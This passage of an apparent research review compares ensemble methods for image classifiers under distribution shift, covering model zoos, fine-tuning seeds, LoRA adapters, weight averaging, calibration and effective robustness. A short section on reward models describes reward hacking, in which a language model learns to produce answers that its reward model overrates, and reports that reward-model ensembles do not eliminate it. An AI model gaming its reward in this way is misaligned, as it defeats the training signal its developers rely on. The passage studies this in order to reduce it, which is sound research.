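On CIFAR-10, the best single network missed 11.0% of unfamiliar images on average across five test sets, and all seven networks together missed 3.8%. On a harder test, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the best single network missed 38.8% and the seven together missed 18.3%. All seven were trained on CIFAR-10 and differed in architecture and, in one case, in the loss function. Despite the paper's title, their pretraining data did not differ.

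The ImageNet experiment used five networks that differed in architecture and pretraining. Here are the shares of unfamiliar images missed, so lower is better:

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50, contrastive training | Best transformer overall | All five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | 30.2% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 49.0% | 49.6% | 48.9% |
| Places | 59.2% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
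| Textures | 15.6% | 38.4% | 4.6% |
| Average | 38.5% | 36.5% | 28.1% |

On three of the four sets, the ensemble does about as well as the better of the two networks shown, and it clearly beats both only on textures. Most of its average advantage comes from containing a good network for each kind of image, since choosing the best single network for each set would give 30.6%. Making that choice requires knowing which unfamiliar images to expect, so the ensemble is still useful. Xue and colleagues did not test a seed ensemble with the same procedure, which would have shown how much the variety of networks matters.

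### Choosing from a model zoo

A "model zoo" is a collection of pretrained networks that anyone can download. Two groups used one for domain generalization, where a classifier learns from several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is tested on another kind, such as sketches. Neither group retrained the backbones for its main results, so the methods take little compute to train.

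*ZooD* (Dong, Muhammad et al., 2022) ranked 35 backbones by how well their features transferred from some training domains to another. It joined the features of the top three and trained one linear classifier on them. A further step discarded uninformative features.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization using Pretrained Models without Fine-tuning*, averaged predictions instead. A small additional network, which learns only from the training domains, estimates which backbones will handle each image best, and the method takes a weighted average of the top six backbones' predictions. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains across the same five datasets.

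| Pool | Best single backbone | Plain ensemble | Ensemble with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 35 backbones | 69.1% | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Li and colleagues, 15 backbones pretrained on ImageNet | 62.7% | 44.5% | 69.4% |
| Li and colleagues, the same 15 and two CLIP models | 71.5% | 46.0% | 74.1% |

Most of the improvement in Dong and colleagues' results comes from finding a good backbone. A conventional fine-tuned network averages 63.3% on these datasets, while the top-ranked backbone alone reaches 69.1%. Joining three backbones adds 0.8 points, and discarding features adds 1.1, mostly on one dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they do not control for the effect of better pretrained models.

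Keeping the backbone fixed helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On PACS, a dataset of photographs and artworks, the top-ranked backbone reached 96.0% with only its last layer trained and 90.6% with the whole network fine-tuned. On the wildlife photographs, a fixed backbone reached 37.3%, and full fine-tuning raised this to about 52.6%.

The "plain ensemble" column shows how badly an unselected mixture can do. Combining networks that make different mistakes helps little when many of them are usually wrong. Dong and colleagues combined three backbones that had already ranked highly, whereas Li and colleagues drew theirs at random for each image from a pool that included old and weak networks such as AlexNet. The average in Li and colleagues' study was 18 points worse than the best single backbone.

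Li and colleagues' ensemble of 15 ImageNet-pretrained backbones, which selects suitable members for each image, beats the best single backbone by 6.7 points. This comparison is demanding because they picked the single backbone by its score on the test domains. The 15 backbones share their pretraining data and differ mainly in architecture, and in a few cases in training objective. Such variety can therefore help under shift when the ensemble selects members for each image.

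Adding the two CLIP models raised the best single backbone's score by 8.8 points and the ensemble's by 4.7, so the ensemble's lead shrank to 2.6 points. The effect varied by dataset. On PACS, the best single backbone's score rose from 79.7% to 95.4%. On the wildlife photographs, adding CLIP changed neither the best single backbone's score (49.2%) nor the ensemble's (56.8%), so the ensemble kept its 7.6-point lead.

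Li and colleagues also list results for an earlier method that averages six training runs of one fine-tuned backbone, which is close to a seed ensemble. It reached 68.0% with an ImageNet-pretrained network and 72.7% with one pretrained on a much larger dataset. The mixed ensembles were 1.4 points better in both cases, but with only ImageNet pretraining, the earlier method scored higher on two of the five datasets. The earlier method also retrained its networks fully, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing backbones.

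*SIMPLE* (2023) applies the same approach to a much larger collection. None of its 283 pretrained models did best on every unseen domain, and enlarging the pool improved accuracy by a further 6.1%. The project recommends prioritizing diversity over size when building a pool. However, a larger or more varied pool is also more likely to contain one excellent backbone for a given dataset, so this advice has the same confound as the gain from CLIP.

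Pretraining data can also include images like those in the shifted test set. A model pretrained on a huge collection of web images has probably seen many sketches and cartoons, so its success on them doesn't show that it would cope with kinds of images it hasn't seen. Many newer backbones learn from overlapping web data, so they may make more similar mistakes than ResNet-50 and ALIGN did. It would be worth measuring their error inconsistency on a few hundred labelled examples from the intended task before paying to run several of them.

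## What is left to vary when every member starts from one pretrained model?

Running several backbones takes a lot of compute, so people often fine-tune one pretrained model several times and average the results. These fine-tuned models usually differ less than networks trained from scratch, so changing the seed adds less diversity. Varying the output module, the training images or the training objective can add more, though few studies have tested this under distribution shift. Starting from several pretrained models works better than starting from one in the studies that have compared them.

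When a network trains from scratch, a new seed changes every initial weight. In fine-tuning, a new seed changes only the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights. The new weights are usually in a new output layer, and sometimes in adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a frozen network. All other weights start from the same values, and fine-tuning often changes them only slightly.

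### The cost of a shared starting point

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when all its members start from the same pretrained model. They took five ResNet-50 checkpoints (saved sets of weights), each pretrained separately on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a set of scenes in 397 classes. Each ensemble had five members, from either five fine-tuning runs of one checkpoint or one run of each checkpoint. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. The star ensemble is their own method, which also starts from one checkpoint.

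| Pretraining | Task | One checkpoint | Five checkpoints | Star ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| | SUN-397 | 62.2% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| Without labels | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| | SUN-397 | 65.8% | 67.0% | 66.4% |

Ensembles built from five pretrained checkpoints beat those built from one in every row, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Within each kind of pretraining, the checkpoints share their architecture, data and objective, so the gain comes from the pretraining seed. Mustafa and colleagues found a similar advantage for pretraining seeds over fine-tuning seeds. Varying the fine-tuning hyperparameters did not close the gap.

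Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint stay in the same low-loss region. Accuracy remains high along the straight line between two members' weights, which is not true of networks trained from scratch.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tried to make the members more different with snapshot ensembling, which trains one network in cycles. Each cycle raises the learning rate, lowers it again and saves a copy. Low learning rates left the copies too similar for averaging to help much. When the rates were high and the cycles long, the copies left the shared region and did worse on test images while still fitting the training images, because they were overfitting the new task and losing the benefit of pretraining.

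Snapshots drift further from the pretrained weights with every cycle. The star ensemble avoids this by fine-tuning one network normally and then training each of the others separately from that network's weights. It beat an ensemble of five ordinary fine-tuning runs in five of the six comparisons but never matched an ensemble started from five pretrained checkpoints.

This advantage disappeared under shift. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the star ensemble did worse than five ordinary runs from one checkpoint. Ensembles of snapshots that had stayed very close together gained almost nothing from extra members, although they had improved slowly with size on clean images. Anyone choosing a method by its accuracy on clean images would therefore have picked one that did worse under shift.

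### Fifteen seeds, nearly the same predictions

Seeds can matter even less when most of the network is frozen. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts activity in 1,000 brain regions from the video, sound and transcript of what a person is watching. Four people were scanned while watching the sitcom *Friends* and several films. The model's score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

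The main backbone, Qwen3-Omni, has about 32 billion weights. Ying and colleagues froze it and trained adapters using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trainable update to a frozen weight matrix W:

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, here 16. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B and A together have about 131,000 numbers to train, instead of the 16.8 million in W.

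They trained the same model from 15 seeds and compared what the adapters had changed relative to the frozen model. The agreement scores below are close to 0 for unrelated changes and equal 1 for changes in the same direction.

| What changed | Agreement between two seeds |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of one adapted module | 0.151 |
| Features after one layer | 0.355 |
| Features after 16 layers | 0.595 |
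| Features that reach the output module | 0.860 |
| Predictions | 0.934 |

The members' LoRA updates are nearly orthogonal, as the weights were in Fort and colleagues' networks, but here the predictions are nearly the same. LoRA makes orthogonal updates almost inevitable. Every row of an update BA is a combination of the 16 rows of A, which start at random and change little during training. Two random sets of 16 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly overlap, regardless of what the networks compute. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of diversity for LoRA ensembles.

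The 0.934 figure covers only the change from the frozen model. The frozen model is identical for all seeds, so their full predictions agree even more closely. The part specific to one seed is about 10% of the full prediction's size, and its correlation with measured brain activity is −0.003, so it is essentially noise.

These figures give a rough limit on what more seeds could add. Removing noise of that size would multiply the correlation by 1/√(1 − 0.104²), or about 1.005, raising the score from 0.326 to 0.328. Ying and colleagues found that ensembles varying only the seed stop improving after about 12 members.

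#### What did help

Changing the backbone or the output module made the members' errors less alike, but changing the LoRA rank, the layer that feeds the output module or the training data made little difference. The correlation between two members' errors hardly changed when they shared 44% of their training data instead of 99%.

The best ensemble combined 261 models with various backbones, output modules and settings. It scored 0.348 on the validation episodes, compared with 0.331 for the best single model. A selected group of 15 scored 0.347. Some of the full ensemble's gain over the best single model came from weighting rather than varied members, because the method fits a separate weight for each member in each brain region. A plain average of the 261 models scored 0.340, so the fitted weights contributed almost half of the improvement.

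Diversity alone also predicted ensemble scores poorly. Among random groups of 20 models, the average correlation between members' errors explained 5% of the variation in scores and the members' average accuracy explained 23%, but together they explained 97%. The more distinctive models tended to be less accurate, so the two effects partly masked each other.

The mixed ensemble of 15 kept its advantage on unfamiliar films, scoring 0.247 compared with 0.228 for the best single model. On a new season of *Friends*, the scores were 0.341 and 0.327. But the analysis of seeds seems to use only *Friends* episodes, so we can't tell from it whether seeds diverge more on the films.

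The result for seeds may not apply to many other fine-tuned models. The study covers four people and one kind of material, and its adapters train for a single pass over the data. A small change in a predicted activity level barely affects a correlation, but a similar change can flip a classifier's answer. The design also removes variation in the output layer, one of the few things a seed can change. After training, Ying and colleagues recompute this linear layer with a formula that has a single solution, and they compare the seeds' predictions through one shared output layer. In ordinary fine-tuning, each member keeps its own output layer, and the differences between these layers can matter under shift.

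### Giving members different training images

Members that start from one model can also train on differently altered versions of the training images. *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on crop segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, for example as cauliflower or soil. All members were snapshots from a single training run that started from one pretrained network.

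Farag and colleagues compared two kinds of ensemble under 80 simulated shifts, once training LoRA adapters and once training the whole network. In the first kind, the members differed only because the learning rate rose and fell during training. In the second, each member also had its own augmentation policy, with random rotations and flips.

Augmentation improved calibration both with LoRA and when training the whole network. It also improved segmentation with LoRA, but made it worse when training the whole network. The paper suggests that training fewer weights helps LoRA make better use of augmented data.

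However, the ensembles without varied augmentation had no augmentation at all. Rotating and flipping images can make a single network more robust, so the improvement may not come from differences between members. A fairer control would give every member the same augmentation.

Training only adapters did not clearly help or hurt under shift. In a separate test on sweet peppers, the LoRA and fully trained ensembles segmented shifted images about equally well, but the fully trained one was significantly better calibrated (average ECE of 0.020 versus 0.030). This qualifies the abstract's emphasis on LoRA's stable calibration under shift. The paper also gives two very different ECEs for the LoRA ensemble on clean pepper images, 0.0026 and 0.0187, so its calibration results need some caution.

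### Averaging weights instead of predictions

The weights of networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay close together, so averaging them sometimes produces a single working network. That network takes no more compute to run than one member, but averaging limits how different the members can be.

Write f(θᵢ) for the predictions of a network with weights θᵢ, and θ̄ for the average weights. Near θ̄,

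f(θᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄)·(θᵢ − θ̄) + terms that grow with the squared distance

The deviations θᵢ − θ̄ sum to zero, so the middle term disappears when averaged over the members. If the members are close together, their average prediction is then close to f(θ̄), the prediction of the averaged network.

Averaging the weights of networks can fail completely when those weights are far apart. For example, a small network that computes max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) returns the absolute value of x when its weights are 1 and −1, and swapping the two weights doesn't change its output. But averaging the original network's weights with the swapped ones makes both weights zero, so the new network always returns zero. Averaging the two networks' predictions would still give the absolute value of x.

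In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, dropout and data order across 20 runs, then tested the networks on artworks. A single network reached 62.9% accuracy.

| How the 20 members start and train | Average the weights | Average the predictions |
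|---|---|---|
| Same initial output layer, moderate hyperparameters | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different initial output layers, moderate hyperparameters | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Same initial output layer, extreme hyperparameters | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Giving each member its own initial output layer improves the prediction ensemble by 1.4 points but makes the averaged network 2.3 points worse. With 60 members, the prediction ensemble gains 2.0 points. Some of the variation from fine-tuning seeds can therefore help under shift, though the evidence comes from only one test domain.

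Extreme hyperparameters hurt both prediction ensembling and weight averaging. They produce weak members, which makes the prediction ensemble somewhat worse. They also push the members' weights too far apart to average well, so the averaged network is less accurate than a typical single network.

#### How much do varied runs add?

Ramé and colleagues also tested weight averaging on five datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark for classifying images from unseen domains. In their stronger setup, they trained the output layer first and gave all runs that common start. The average accuracies were:

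- **One network:** 65.6%.
- **Weights averaged along one run:** 67.1%.
- **Weights averaged over 20 runs:** 67.6%.
- **Predictions averaged over 20 runs:** 67.2%.

Most of the gain comes from averaging itself, since averaging across separate runs adds only half a point over averaging checkpoints from one run. The 20 runs varied seeds and hyperparameters together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

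Varying the training objective also helped slightly. On the artworks, an averaged network reached 67.8% accuracy with the best single objective and 68.4% with a mix of three. With 60 runs, these rose to 68.4% and 69.1%. The objectives were similar enough that the networks' weights could still be averaged.

Averaging weights can work better than averaging predictions when the members are similar. Ramé and colleagues found a small, consistent advantage, which they do not fully explain. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a larger one on corrupted CIFAR-100, where averaging the weights of their star ensemble beat both averaging its predictions and an ordinary ensemble from one checkpoint. On clean images, averaging the star ensemble's weights and averaging its predictions gave almost the same accuracy.

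Neither method can correct a misleading cue that every member has learned. Ramé and colleagues distinguish shifts that only change how images look from shifts that change how a cue relates to the label. They tested the second kind on coloured digits, where the correlation between colour and label reverses between training and test, and weight averaging failed.

### Reward models

Shared errors are a particular problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The language model learns to produce answers with high scores, so it tends to find ones that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. Unlike fog or a new camera, reward hacking shifts the distribution specifically toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

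Suppose answer A deserves a score of 0.6 and answer B deserves 0.4, but one reward model gives B 0.9. Used alone, that model picks the wrong answer. If two other reward models score B correctly, the average for B is 0.57, and the ensemble picks A. But if all three give B 0.9, the ensemble still picks B.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models that differed in their pretraining seed with ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. It used both kinds to train a language model by reinforcement learning and to choose among answers that a model had already written. Both did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalized better.

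This agrees with the image results of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, even though the kind of shift is very different. But pretraining several language models just to get different reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for sources of diversity that need less.

Reward models that share a pretrained backbone can each have their own linear output layer or their own LoRA adapters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear output layers. Adapters let members compute different features, whereas linear output layers can only weigh the same features differently. *UMM-RM* also describes work on making reward models more reliable on unfamiliar inputs by averaging the weights of models trained under different conditions.

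Even ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that several forms of it persisted because all the reward models made similar errors.

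## Which kinds of diversity improve calibration on shifted data?

Averaging the predictions of members that disagree lowers confidence, and networks are usually overconfident on shifted data, so almost any kind of diversity can improve calibration there. Random seeds alone provide much of the benefit. Varying the architecture can add more, but varying hyperparameters has shown no reliable gain in expected calibration error (ECE). Evidence on pretrained backbones is limited because the main comparisons under shift report only accuracy. The members' confidence before averaging can affect calibration more than the source of their diversity.

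### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose two ensemble members return the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the same image. Each has a confidence of 0.8, but in a different class. Their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), so the ensemble's confidence is 0.45. If both members had returned (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the ensemble's confidence would have been 0.8.

In general, let ŷ be the class that the ensemble predicts. No member can give ŷ more than its own highest probability, so

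ensemble confidence = (1/M) Σ fᵢ(ŷ) ≤ (1/M) Σ max fᵢ = average member confidence

An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities is as confident as its members are on average only if they all predict the same class. When they predict different classes, which happens more often under shift, the ensemble is less confident than that average.

Wu and Gales (2021) point out in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble more accurate than its calibrated members must be underconfident, by at least the gain in accuracy. This is because the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy, and the ensemble's confidence is no higher than that average. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members are on average, so calibrating the members usually leaves the ensemble underconfident.

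When ensemble members are overconfident, higher accuracy and lower confidence both improve calibration. Suppose members are right on 60% of shifted images with an average confidence of 0.75, and the ensemble is right on 65% with an average confidence of 0.67. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02.

### When ensembles become underconfident

Temperature scaling can correct either problem. It divides a network's logits z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

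pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For example, with two classes and T = 5, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.71. The usual method is to choose the T that minimizes NLL on validation data.

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, tried this on seed ensembles. These are their results on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images:

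| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of them | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of those | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble with one temperature, fitted after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Averaging the calibrated networks made ECE six times as large. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points, and the ECE of 0.132 implies that confidence fell by roughly 5.6 points. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging first and calibrating afterwards. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so the plain ensembles were underconfident.

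The problem is worse with mixup, a popular training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, which teaches the network to be less confident. This can correct a single overconfident network, but combining such networks in an ensemble lowers confidence again.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues measured the effect in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020), using ensembles of four Wide ResNets trained from different seeds. They also tested AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of one image and keeps its label, and their own version of mixup, which they apply only to classes where the network is overconfident. The table gives ECE.

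| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.008 | 0.098 | 0.021 | 0.138 |
| Mixup | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.089 |
| Mixup on some classes | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| AugMix | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.051 | 0.067 |

Mixup makes ensemble calibration much worse on clean images but better on corrupted ones, where the ordinary ensemble is overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble with the best calibration on clean images has the worst on corrupted images. Mixup also raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 54.1% to 61.0%, so lower confidence doesn't fully explain the better calibration. AugMix raised accuracy to 68.2%. Wen and colleagues argue that AugMix can be combined with ensembles without harming calibration because it leaves labels unchanged, but in their results for seed ensembles on clean CIFAR-100,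 it more than doubles expected calibration error.

Averaging improves calibration under shift only when the members are overconfident enough, which is not always the case. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on noisy images. Ensembling raised ECE from 0.066 to 0.151, and fitting a temperature after averaging lowered it to 0.017. Even without the temperature, ensembling raised accuracy by five points, which improved NLL from 1.237 to 1.145 and the Brier score from 0.549 to 0.511 even though calibration got worse.

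### Calibrating before or after averaging

Later work on in-distribution data supports Rahaman and Thiery's advice for seed ensembles. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared a separate temperature for each member with one shared temperature chosen for the whole ensemble. On CIFAR-10, separate temperatures improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. The shared temperature improved calibration on three of their four tasks, often modestly, and could worsen it on the molecule task.

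Under shift, the better order may be reversed, with members calibrated before they are averaged. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue samples with a different stain. Calibrating the members first gave better calibration on shifted data than calibrating the ensemble after averaging.

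The mechanism above can explain the conflict. An ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident on familiar data, which can offset the overconfidence that shift causes. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often comes with worse calibration on familiar data, so whether to calibrate before or after averaging depends on how much shift one expects.

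Another method tested for lowering confidence adds a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data. This improved single models' calibration under shift, but for ensembles it worsened the trade-off between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large pretrained networks such as CLIP) had the best calibration overall.

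### Combining a standard model with a robust one

When members are very different, calibrating them before averaging can also improve accuracy. Suppose one member gives cat a probability of 0.99 but is right only about 70% of the time at that confidence. Another is well calibrated and gives dog 0.8 and cat 0.2. The average for cat is 0.595, so the ensemble predicts cat. Applying a temperature of 5 to the first member lowers its 0.99 to 0.71 and the average for cat to 0.46, so the ensemble predicts dog. Members that differ only in their seed tend to be overconfident by similar amounts, so no member outweighs the others in this way.

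Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined pairs of unlike models. Typically, one (the "standard" model) does better on familiar data and the other (the "robust" model) does better under shift. On ImageNet, for example, the robust model is zero-shot CLIP and the standard model is a fine-tuned one. They chose each model's temperature so that its average confidence matched its accuracy on familiar validation data, then averaged the two models' probabilities. Here are the average accuracies across 11 natural shifts:

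| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Both, calibrated and averaged | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The calibration step matters most when the two models' confidence is badly mismatched. When the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, it raised the ensemble's accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%. On six other datasets, the gain was 0.1 to 1.3 points. Choosing the members' weights by accuracy on familiar data worked worse under shift than a plain average, presumably because it gives more weight to the standard model.

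Mixing the two kinds of model added little under shift. On a subset of the datasets, the mixed pair reached 76.5% on shifted data, compared with 76.2% for two robust models. Its advantage was larger on familiar data, where it reached 91.8% compared with 89.7%. Mixing hurt results on three other datasets, where a misleading cue, such as water behind waterbirds, reverses under shift. On those datasets, the mixed pair averaged about 75%, compared with 83% for the robust model alone.

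These results concern accuracy. The temperatures did not keep the members calibrated under shift: the standard models' average ECE rose from 0.016 on familiar data to 0.113 on shifted data, and the robust models' rose from 0.023 to 0.068. Kumar and colleagues don't report the ensemble's ECE, but the ensemble's confidence can't exceed its members' average confidence, which limits how overconfident it can be. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy on shifted data, in percentage points.

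| Shifted data | Standard | Robust | Ensemble, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subtypes of object | 15.4 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| New species of animal | 11.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Land cover in Africa | 16.3 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Cropland in other US states | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Faces with hats | 11.0 | 13.8 | 10.2 |

In four of the five cases, the ensemble must be less overconfident than either member. In the test on photographs, it must be underconfident by at least five points, because the standard model's confidence was so low. Combining dissimilar models can therefore reduce overconfidence even when the temperatures are set using familiar data. The figures don't show whether two similar models would have done as well.

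### Comparing the kinds of diversity

Small differences in ECE are not reliable enough to rank kinds of diversity. Wu and Gales mostly report error ranges of 0.002 to 0.004 for their stronger networks on CIFAR-100. The hyper-deep ensemble's improvement of 0.003 with a Wide ResNet on the same dataset is about that size.

Other measures of calibration can also give different results from ECE. When Wu and Gales fitted a temperature after averaging, ECE fell for all four of their architectures, but a kernel-based measure that considers every class probability got slightly worse for all four. Larger effects seem less likely to depend on the choice of measure. Wen and colleagues checked their results on mixup with two less biased estimators of calibration error, and the methods ranked in the same order under both as under ECE.

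**Hyperparameters.** Wenzel and colleagues found no significant improvement in ECE over varying only seeds, although NLL clearly improved.

Zaidi and colleagues report that varying the architectures in an ensemble reduced expected calibration error by up to 40% on CIFAR-10, but they selected the ensemble members using corrupted images. Premchandar and colleagues seem to have used only clean images for selection, and their improvement under corruption was slight.

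Wu and Gales also combined four architectures in a weighted average, with ten calibrated networks from each. The mixture had an ECE of 0.022 on clean CIFAR-100, no better than the separate groups. Applying a final temperature after averaging lowered it to 0.012, compared with 0.016 for the best single group. Ensembles that mix architectures may therefore benefit from calibration both before and after averaging, at least on unshifted data. The mixture had 40 networks and each group had ten, so its advantage may not come from architecture alone.

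In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) trained each ensemble member with a different kind of image augmentation, which improved accuracy and calibration on both familiar and shifted data. They also included some unaltered images to avoid harming calibration on familiar data.

**Backbones.** Mustafa and colleagues' comparison under shift covers only accuracy, but single backbones can differ greatly in calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on top of 16 frozen networks and tested them on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other corruptions. On two datasets where every network received the same colour images, clean ECE was 0.023 for backbones pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for general-purpose backbones. Under moderate cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively.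 Clean calibration therefore gives little guidance on which backbones to put in an ensemble.

Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles could counteract the loss of calibration. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The backbones stayed frozen, so the members of each ensemble could probably differ only in the small classifier and therefore could not disagree much. An ensemble that mixes backbones might do better.

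### Does disagreement reveal unknown inputs?

If members disagree more on strange inputs, disagreement might serve as a warning that an image belongs to no known class. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five ResNet-50s trained from different seeds on 200 ImageNet classes. They measured disagreement by mutual information, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

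mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

In the three-class example, the average of the two members' predictions has an entropy of 0.95 and each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.64, so the mutual information is 0.31. If both members instead returned the maximally uncertain prediction (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), all three entropies would be 1.10 and the mutual information would be zero, because their predictions would not differ.

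This happened often in their tests. The table gives averages over nine sets of unfamiliar images. The last column is the false positive rate, again with 95% of familiar images accepted.

| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |
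| Average energy of the members | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Disagreement between ensemble members, used alone, does worse than the entropy of one network. It did comparatively well only on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a ResNet makes confident but wrong predictions on them. The members' predictions on these images were probably confident enough to differ strongly.

The ensemble still beats a single network when the members' uncertainty scores are averaged. Xia and Bouganis argue that different members fail to recognize different unfamiliar images, so averaging helps for the same reason that it improves accuracy. Even a single network does better with energy, a score computed from the logits, than with entropy, but it still misses 47.7% of the unfamiliar images. The five members differed only in their seed, so disagreement between different architectures or backbones could be more informative.

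## Does diversity give robustness beyond what higher test accuracy brings?

Diversity among networks trained on the same data mostly does not give robustness beyond what higher test accuracy brings. Under shift, an ensemble is usually about as accurate as a single network that matches it on ordinary test images, whether its members differ in architecture or only in seed. The main exception is the architecture search by Zaidi and colleagues, whose varied ensembles gained far more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Much of that gain probably comes from using corrupted images to choose the members. Pretraining on other data can make single models more accurate under shift than their ordinary test accuracy would predict, and ensembles that contain such models seem to share this advantage.

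### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of many single networks on ordinary and shifted data. The two accuracies fell close to a line, so a network's ordinary accuracy predicts its accuracy under shift fairly well. A model is effectively robust if it beats this prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted by the line

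Suppose single networks that score 94% on ordinary images score 68% on shifted ones, and each extra point of ordinary accuracy brings two extra points under shift. An ensemble that scores 95% on ordinary images should then score 70% on shifted ones. If it does, its effective robustness is zero, because a single network with 95% ordinary accuracy would have gained the same two points under shift. If it scores 73%, its effective robustness is three points, the part of the gain that higher ordinary accuracy can't explain.

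An ensemble with no effective robustness can still be well worth using. Papers often address whether diversity can help under shift, but not whether it helps by more than test accuracy predicts. For example, *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) cites empirical and theoretical work showing that diverse ensembles can generalize better to shifted data, which could be true even if their effective robustness were zero.

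### Ensembles on the single-model line

In 2022, Abe and colleagues directly tested whether ensemble diversity gives robustness beyond what higher test accuracy brings. They reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues, covering 32 architectures, and 78 ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues. For seed ensembles, they used five seeds of each of ten CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet architectures, and averaged four networks at a time.

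On ImageNetV2, straight lines fitted separately to the ensembles and the single networks were almost the same, and each explained 99% of the variation in error. The fit was looser for CIFAR-10. The paper's appendix gives identical regression figures for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so at least one of those two tables must be wrong.

The accuracies of a few individual models show the pattern without relying on the regression:

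| Model | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of VGG-11 networks | 93.4% | 67.9% |
| Ensemble of GoogLeNet networks | 93.7% | 69.1% |
| One 18-layer Wide ResNet, width 2 | 93.9% | 68.6% |
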